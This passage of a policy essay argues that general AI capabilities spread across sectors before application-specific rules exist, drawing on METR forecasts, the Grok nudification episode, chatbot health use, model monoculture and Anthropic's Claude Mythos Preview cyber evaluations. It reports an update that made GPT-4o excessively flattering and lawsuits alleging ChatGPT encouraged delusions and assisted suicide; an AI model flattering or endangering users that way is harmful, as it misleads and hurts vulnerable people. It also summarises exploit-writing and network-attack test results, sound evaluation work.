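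Even a well-chosen test could miss the warning. At a 3.4% success rate, twenty independent attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one success. An evaluator who makes twenty attempts could therefore see no successes, while an attacker who makes the same number could still get one.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. Steps can affect one another. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list pairing words with numbers, then asked them to look up one word at a time and keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of those answering without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Reasoning models did not have this problem. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task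 hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open models and found that doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared. Both effects make *p*ᵏ too high for long tasks, but an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than *p*ᵏ suggests.

Ord originally found that a constant failure rate per minute of the time a human would need fitted METR's data well, so doubling a task's length squared the chance of success. In 2026 he withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that failure becomes less likely as a task proceeds. Ruiqi Zhao then showed that the data can't establish that either, because the combined results can form the same curve if every task has its own constant failure rate and some tasks are harder than others.

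Success rates vary widely between tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An attacker who keeps trying may therefore gain less than the twenty-attempt calculation implies, because there are some tasks the model cannot do.

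Average success over many tasks rises more smoothly than success at any one of them. Easy tasks become feasible early and hard ones late, which spreads out the sudden changes. A regulator looking at the average might see steady progress while models go from nearly always failing at a particular task to usually succeeding.

### What people can forecast

Developers can forecast a model's average loss, a measure of its prediction error, quite well before they train it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that loss falls reliably as developers add data and computation to pretraining, the initial stage of learning from broad data. Lower loss correlates reasonably well with better performance on useful tasks, so companies could invest with some confidence and regulators had a rough idea of what to expect. But models with the same loss can still have different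 capabilities. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities under conditions unlike those in training.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from broad benchmarks, though trends change. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Another of its analyses, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the acceleration on this index to April 2024 and a smaller acceleration in METR's measurements to October 2024.

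The measured pace of progress also depends on the choice of tasks and on where the trend line breaks. When METR (2026) expanded its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time for task length since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on the breakpoint.

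METR later used internal data to look for a trend break inside Anthropic, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The choice of index may also matter. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. Outsiders can't fully check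 METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Individual forecasts have sometimes been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a prediction that, by the end of 2026, the best model would complete half of tasks that take a person 24 hours. The long-run trend had pointed to slightly under 20 hours. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, one doubling short of the forecast with ten months left. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so even a correct 24-hour forecast would have been hard to confirm with those tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

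A hospital deciding whether to rely on an agent may need to know how long a task the agent can complete 99% of the time, but performance at such high reliability is harder still to predict. Hamilton found that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, yet Ord points out that one of them puts this task length at a twentieth of what the other does.

Evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

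The second premise is therefore too strong. Developers plan many of the important gains, and anyone following the benchmarks can foresee broad improvement. But they usually can't foresee when a particular ability will become reliable enough to matter, or the full range of tasks a model will be able to do. Legislators could partly address this by writing rules early for uses they can already imagine, with duties that begin only when someone puts AI to that use. These rules wouldn't cover uses legislators hadn't imagined, and legislators would have to decide how strict to be without knowing how capable the models would be. The gap argument still works with a weaker premise, which is that models gain some important abilities before lawmakers can specify the uses that need rules.

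### Gains after pretraining

Models can also gain abilities after pretraining. Having existing large models write out intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, raised their scores. Wei and colleagues found that it helped only models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP, so tests on smaller models would have given little reason to expect the improvement.

Further training can have a larger effect. On the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one go when it had to answer directly. R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, completed more than 100, and GPT-5, the best model Sinha and colleagues tested, completed more than 2,100. Testing V3 alone would have given a poor idea of what DeepSeek could soon make from it, much as testing Kimi K2.5 would not have shown what Cursor's training could add.

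Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off improvement, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. It cannot tell how much each change contributed, because developers started using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per question at around the same time. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, but it also had little earlier data for comparison.

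Caputo argues that this shift weakens two advantages regulators had while progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs. Those runs needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators could see who was conducting them and roughly how capable the resulting models would be. They could also limit the burden of regulation to a few wealthy companies. Progress through new training methods might come from more companies and be harder to predict, and it makes compute thresholds less effective. Caputo wrote in early 2025, when he thought pretraining might be reaching its limits. He also allowed that companies could next find a predictable way to scale up computation for reasoning, or automated research, which would keep the largest companies ahead.

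He suggests that regulators who can't monitor every company should instead monitor the sources of progress, such as a new training method, since there will probably be fewer methods than companies using them. A regulator who understood how reinforcement learning produced the first reasoning models could have expected similar gains from other developers with strong pretrained models. That warning would have been useful even without a list of the tasks those models would learn to do.

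## General capabilities in wide use before any application was defined

The gap argument's third premise is that new abilities reach many sectors before anyone has described the uses they make possible. This is true only if an ability spreads quickly and its uses are unforeseen. One can happen without the other, as when an ability spreads quickly but legislators described its misuse years earlier, or when nobody notices what people do with an ability that spreads slowly. How fast an ability spreads depends largely on how people get access to the model.

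### How one model reaches many sectors

General capabilities reach the public most directly through chatbots. A nurse, a landlord and a fifteen-year-old can use the same chatbot for quite different things, without any company building an application for each use. Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that people might use ChatGPT in health care today and in space exploration tomorrow. Harris wanted rules on models for the most extreme risks and rules on applications for the rest.

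Direct use also removes the deployer, a party that application rules rely on. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. When someone at home asks a chatbot about chest pain, there is therefore no deployer, and any duties fall on the provider alone.

An update can also change the model beneath products that people already use. A company's software typically sends text to a model over the internet and receives text back, so the developer can replace the model without the company rewriting its software. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively flattering, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The update affected people using ChatGPT for purposes as different as drafting contracts and asking whether to leave a marriage.

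Agents spread differently, because they act through accounts their users already hold. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Customers' AI is now operating inside banks and shops that have not bought or assessed an AI system and may see only a customer logging in.

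Finally, some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5. The developer can't update or withdraw copies that other people hold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows for this difference. Under its recitals, a provider that keeps control of a system through a website is expected to do more monitoring, and corrective measures are judged partly by how the provider released the system.

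### How many people use these systems

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people alive, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). Many people presumably use both.

By mid-2025, more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The study used software to classify a large sample of conversations so that no person had to read them. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7% of these, or roughly 140 million a day, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, or roughly 50 million.

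People often use AI tools at work that their employer did not choose. Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index Annual Report* surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries and found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own. A larger survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), found that almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as putting confidential information into free public tools. Both surveys are old for this subject, and approved tools have since become more common, but they show why counting only the systems that companies have formally adopted understates use. An employer also won't carry out a deployer's duties if it doesn't know that its recruiters are pasting CVs into a chatbot.

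Regulators have trouble seeing how people use general-purpose models. The Brookings commentary warned in 2024 that mandatory reporting by regulated industries would miss use by private individuals, and that surveys would miss malicious or embarrassing uses. It concluded that the companies selling access were best placed to report what people do with the models, because they hold the logs. OpenAI's data on messages is evidence of this kind, though it arrived after hundreds of millions of people had formed their habits.

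### Sexualised images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned the social network X when this episode began. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's public account on X to alter photographs of women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

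Conger and colleagues estimated conservatively that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children and estimated about three million. The Center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated a total of 23,000.

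The road from there to a European ban took eleven months:

- **19 November 2025:** The European Commission had already proposed the Digital Omnibus, on the date given in ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the proposal contained no such ban.
- **8 January 2026:** X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain features.
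- **12 January:** Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X.
- **14 January:** X said that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images in countries where they were illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.
- **26 January:** The European Commission opened its own investigation. By then Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia had temporarily banned Grok, as Reuters (2026) reported.
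- **13 March:** The member states' governments agreed a negotiating position that included a ban. The date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026).
- **7 May:** Parliament and the governments reached a provisional agreement.
- **8 July:** They signed the law, which entered into force on 27 July.
- **2 December:** The ban began to apply.

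Before the ban, the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, already required X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) asks more specifically whether X submitted a risk assessment before it deployed functions with a critical impact on its risk profile. The duty to do so applied whether or not anyone had listed undressing photographs as a use of AI. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, therefore asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or enforcement of its existing rules.

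X's restrictions applied to Grok's account on the network but not to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

The AI Act's new ban, reproduced in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), is an application rule that also covers how a system is built. A provider breaks it by supplying a system that is intended to make the banned images, or one whose design, training or capabilities make them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose safeguards are inadequate. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such images. According to the recitals, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

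It also covers fewer kinds of images than the scandal involved. For adults, it covers realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. It may therefore not help a woman if Grok generated an image of her in a bikini without her consent, although the estimates above include such images.

Providers who break the EU ban on AI nudification apps face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU that afternoon, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The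 ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October.

This case shows serious harm and very fast spread, but it is weaker evidence that nobody had thought of the use. A single forum hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023, and the Texas bill of early 2025 already prohibited systems capable of producing certain images of this kind. The change at the end of 2025 was that a free and easy tool became part of a large social network. Legislators could have written the ban in 2024, but the EU did not include it in its list of prohibited practices.

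### Health advice and emotional support

People began asking ChatGPT about their symptoms without anyone having launched a medical product. It could discuss almost any illness and keep up a sympathetic conversation for hours, and users discovered this by trying it. OpenAI was slow to notice how far this use had spread. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, the company wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

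Even a tiny share of users can be a large number of people. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't measure whether the conversations helped or hurt them.

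Testing a model alone can also mislead when the model is used for medical advice. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using its usual methods. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the result favours Wang and colleagues' view that risk depends on use, because a regulator who examined only the model would have passed it.

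Which rules applied depended mostly on how the provider described its product. Medical-device law depends on intended purpose, and when OpenAI introduced a dedicated health feature in January 2026, it said the feature was not for diagnosis or treatment. Licensing rules for doctors and therapists were written for people, which left general law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and says it wants to work with the states.

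Some legislatures wrote new rules before those suits. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026, when people had been confiding in chatbots for about three years. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines partly by whether a system can meet a user's social needs. Like the EU's nudification ban, it applies based on what a system can do, regardless of the provider's label.

If the allegations are true, this case shows harm as well as reach. It also fits the third premise better than the Grok episode does, because here the developer had also not foreseen how much people would rely on the use. The premise requires only that a use become common before anyone has written a rule with it in mind. It still applies if people could have imagined the use beforehand, as they could here, since people confided in a simple chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s.

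### Designing proteins and controlling a robot

Two results from November 2026 show how far one general model's abilities now extend. Neither shows harm.

Scientists usually design new proteins with specialised biology models. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models can do this by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five target molecules. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

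An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of twenty would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds (1 − 0.89²⁰). Real designs for one target tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is probably lower.

A binding protein might become a drug, a diagnostic test or a farm chemical, each with its own regulator. Annex III of the AI Act has no entry for designing molecules. But turning a binding protein into a medicine takes much more work, and the medicine must pass clinical trials and win approval before anyone can sell it. Those rules apply however the drug was discovered, so regulators have plenty of time to deal with beneficial uses. Someone pursuing a harmful use would skip the approval process but would still have to do the laboratory work, which Wang and colleagues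 count as a barrier.

The robot result is at an earlier stage. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid to control and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. No safety rule applied to the simulated robot or needed to. A company that put a real one in a warehouse would have to comply with machinery and workplace safety law, and a controller that fails 39 times in 100 would not stay in use for long.

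European machinery makers may find the AI Act's high-risk classification awkward. Whether AI in a product counts as high-risk depends partly on whether it is a "safety component". In July, the European Parliament and Council narrowed that term so that a system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Automation or convenience alone does not count. A language model that moves a robot's arms is there for automation. The Act's original definition also covered components whose failure endangers people, which would be the more natural way to include such a model.

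### When ten sectors depend on one model

Spread also matters for a reason that none of the four cases quite captures. Suppose ten sectors each face a 2% chance per year of a serious fault in the model they rely on. They might use ten separate models with independent faults, or they might all use the same model.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of sectors affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |
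| Chance that at least one is affected | 18.3% | 2% |
| Chance that two or more are affected | 1.6% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 2% |

The average number of failures is the same either way. When the sectors share a model, bad years are less frequent, one in fifty instead of nearly one in five, but all ten sectors fail at once in each of them.

Whether one shared model is worse than ten independent ones depends on how damage adds up. If ten simultaneous failures do ten times the damage of one, the expected damage is the same. Often they will do more, because a hospital in trouble relies on its suppliers, its bank and its phone network still working. If damage grows with the square of the number of sectors affected, the expected damage is 0.236 units with independent models and 2 units with a shared one, about eight and a half times as much. One good model might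 have fewer faults than ten mediocre ones, but on this assumption its yearly risk would have to fall from 2% to about 0.24% to match the expected damage from independent models.

A regulator responsible for one sector would see a 2% risk in either case and could not tell from its own files whether the other nine shared the fault. This limits what assessing AI application by application can detect, even if every application is listed and every deployer does the assessment properly.

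Something similar has happened with ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

Researchers call heavy reliance on one algorithm a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can do damage even without a fault or attack. In the paper's model, employers ranking the same applicants can hire worse people overall when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. If the shared ranking underrates an applicant, every employer makes the same mistake, whereas employers judging separately would each assess the applicant afresh.

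It is less clear how far this carries over to foundation models. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data more often failed the same individuals. When systems shared a foundation model, the results were mixed and seemed to depend on how developers adapted it. The right-hand column above is therefore an extreme case, because ten sectors that fine-tune, prompt and supervise one model differently won't always fail together.

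*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. Buying from several suppliers would therefore help less with shared mistakes than with an outage or a bad update.

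### The case that adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer the main objection to the third premise in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products, people's first use of those products, and the much slower reorganisation of work around them. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a new ability that appears in many sectors' laboratories this year will reach those sectors' core operations over many years, and sector regulators can write rules as it arrives.

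They also distrust headline adoption figures. A survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The economists later put the share at 5.7% for August 2025, which is quick growth from a low level. A figure of a billion weekly users may likewise include many who make only a brief, simple request, such as asking for a recipe.

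Protein and robotics models fit this account well. Laboratories, machines, purchasing departments and licensing bodies come between the model and any consequence. All of them take time, and some can refuse. Hospitals that buy diagnostic software go through similar steps.

The objection is weaker where people use the model directly. Grok's image output rose about fourteenfold between one nine-day period and the next, and no organisation outside X had to change how it worked. Hours of use are also a poor measure of harm from direct use, because an abusive image takes seconds to make, and a conversation about suicide may be a negligible part of ChatGPT's traffic but the most important thing that happens to its user that year. Agents weaken the objection further, since a shop that plans to wait five years before adopting AI may already receive orders from its customers' agents.

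Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that X chose to put Grok's image tools into its network, and that a rule on large platforms already covered that choice. That reply is fair for Grok, but it would not help with someone who runs downloaded weights at home, where there is no platform to regulate.

The third premise therefore holds for some abilities and fails for others, depending roughly on whether the person using the model needs anything besides a computer and an account before the output can affect other people. For example, designing a drug takes a laboratory and years of trials, while someone can find a security flaw in a hospital's software with only a computer and an account.

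## Claude Mythos Preview: one model's cyber ability and the response across sectors

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at attacking software to release to the public. The case is unusually well documented, and this ability matters to many sectors at once because they run much of the same software.

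An attacker needs two skills: finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. People who disagree about Mythos Preview are often talking about different skills.

### Anthropic's tests

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how well two Anthropic models wrote exploits for flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. The company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

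These numbers count successful attempts, not separate flaws, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws involved. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer that a real attacker would also have to get past. In a separate case, according to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview did get past a browser's sandbox by combining four flaws. Both models faced the same simplified conditions, so the difference between 2 and 181 is still good evidence of a large gain at this stage of an attack.

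In a test covering much more software, Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, then graded the worst crash it caused on a five-level scale. Level five means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten programs, all fully up to date.

The model's users did not need much skill. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

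Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that has run cyber tests on AI models since 2023. It had early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, in which the model must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

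AISI also built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. No earlier model had completed it, and Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps.

By a rough calculation, those six extra steps about double the chance of finishing. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step and a 22% chance of finishing. An average of 22 implies about 97.6% per step and a 46% chance. The real completion rates were lower for both models, perhaps because the later steps were harder. The sample is also small, and with 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

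The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no active defenders, AISI did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the first simulation in 6 of 10, up from 3. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the increase on the first simulation, but the newer version did better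 on both.

Anyone relying on tests before release needs to know which version was tested. According to Epoch AI, an early version of Mythos Preview was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. AISI's first published results therefore understated the cyber ability of the version the partners received. AISI warns that later versions of the same model can change its estimate of what AI can do.

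### Seven months ahead of trend

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks could not measure the limit of its ability.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into one cyber index. It estimates that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On that trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 based on the 90% interval.

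So anyone following the benchmarks could have expected this ability, but probably later than it came. Seven more months would have helped software companies prepare, but the EU would have needed longer to pass and apply a law, judging by the eleven months its ban on nudification apps took.

Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit writing, so it supports calling that skill a jump in the sense of a departure from trend. The Firefox and network results suggest that the model also crossed practical thresholds. It is harder to establish whether the ability was unplanned.

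The AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that Anthropic did train Mythos Preview for cyber ability, and that it was probably the first model given serious reinforcement learning on inventing cyberattacks and defending against them. He points to its scores, which rose enormously in cybersecurity, substantially in programming and much less in most other areas. Hacking also suits this kind of training, because there is plenty of open-source software to practise on and a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Millidge calls his account highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

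Millidge and Carlini and colleagues contradict each other about the training, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the training data. If Millidge is right, Mythos Preview is poor evidence that important abilities appear without anyone planning them. But the weaker premise, that models gain some important abilities before lawmakers can specify the uses that need rules, would still hold, because a developer's private plan gives legislators no warning. The ability would also be easier to copy if he is right. He expected that developers using existing open models could reach similar cyber ability within a year.

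### Doubts about finding flaws

Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Among 21 major organisations, newly published serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 for an earlier release. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on using them.

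The open-source project curl transfers data between computers and is part of a great many products. It is a hard test for Mythos Preview because its maintainers had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. In Stenberg (2026), *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead maintainer writes that the model reported five vulnerabilities. Only one was confirmed, and it was of low severity. Three others were mistaken, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found problems any better than the earlier tools had.

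Epoch AI took this to mean that the earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found. That may be so, but both the earlier tools and Mythos Preview missed other vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos test led to fixes for 18 more, including one that was 25 years old. Four were of medium severity and 14 of low severity.

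The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its figures. Anthropic has a reason to withhold some details, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it can later prove it had them in April. The fingerprints prove only that certain documents existed, so nobody can use them to check how serious the flaws are.

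According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview also gave fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious, partly because it could write an exploit to check whether a flaw was real. This saves the human time that is in shortest supply.

### Who learned what, and from whom

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing the day it announced Mythos Preview. The programme gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair important software before other companies released similar models. The named launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026).

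That same Tuesday, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large banks to a meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. According to Bloomberg's sources, the officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. They arranged the meeting at short notice, which was easier because many of the executives were already in Washington.

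The officials had learned about the model from its developer. A source told Reuters that Anthropic "proactively briefed" senior officials and important companies before the release, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Together with Anthropic's own account, the reporting gives this sequence:

| Who | When they learned | How they learned |
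|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In the weeks before 7 April | Its own tests |
| Senior US officials | Before the release | Briefings from Anthropic |
| AISI | Before the release | Its own tests, with access from Anthropic |
| Glasswing launch partners | By 7 April | Anthropic |
| Heads of large US banks | 7 April at the latest | The Treasury and Federal Reserve |
| The public | 7 April | Anthropic's announcement |
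| Canadian officials and banks | Met on 10 April | Anthropic's announcement, if not earlier |

Everyone in the table depended on Anthropic, directly or indirectly. AISI checked independently, but only because the company gave it access. The Bank of England also planned to meet bank and insurance executives, according to a Telegraph report that Bloomberg cites.

Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters attributes the warning to a legal duty. Reuters' source says Anthropic made the approach on its own initiative, and Anthropic says it had already cooperated with the US government on pre-release testing for almost two years. Bessent and Powell were able to call the banks together once someone told them that the ability existed, without first having to classify anyone's use of AI.

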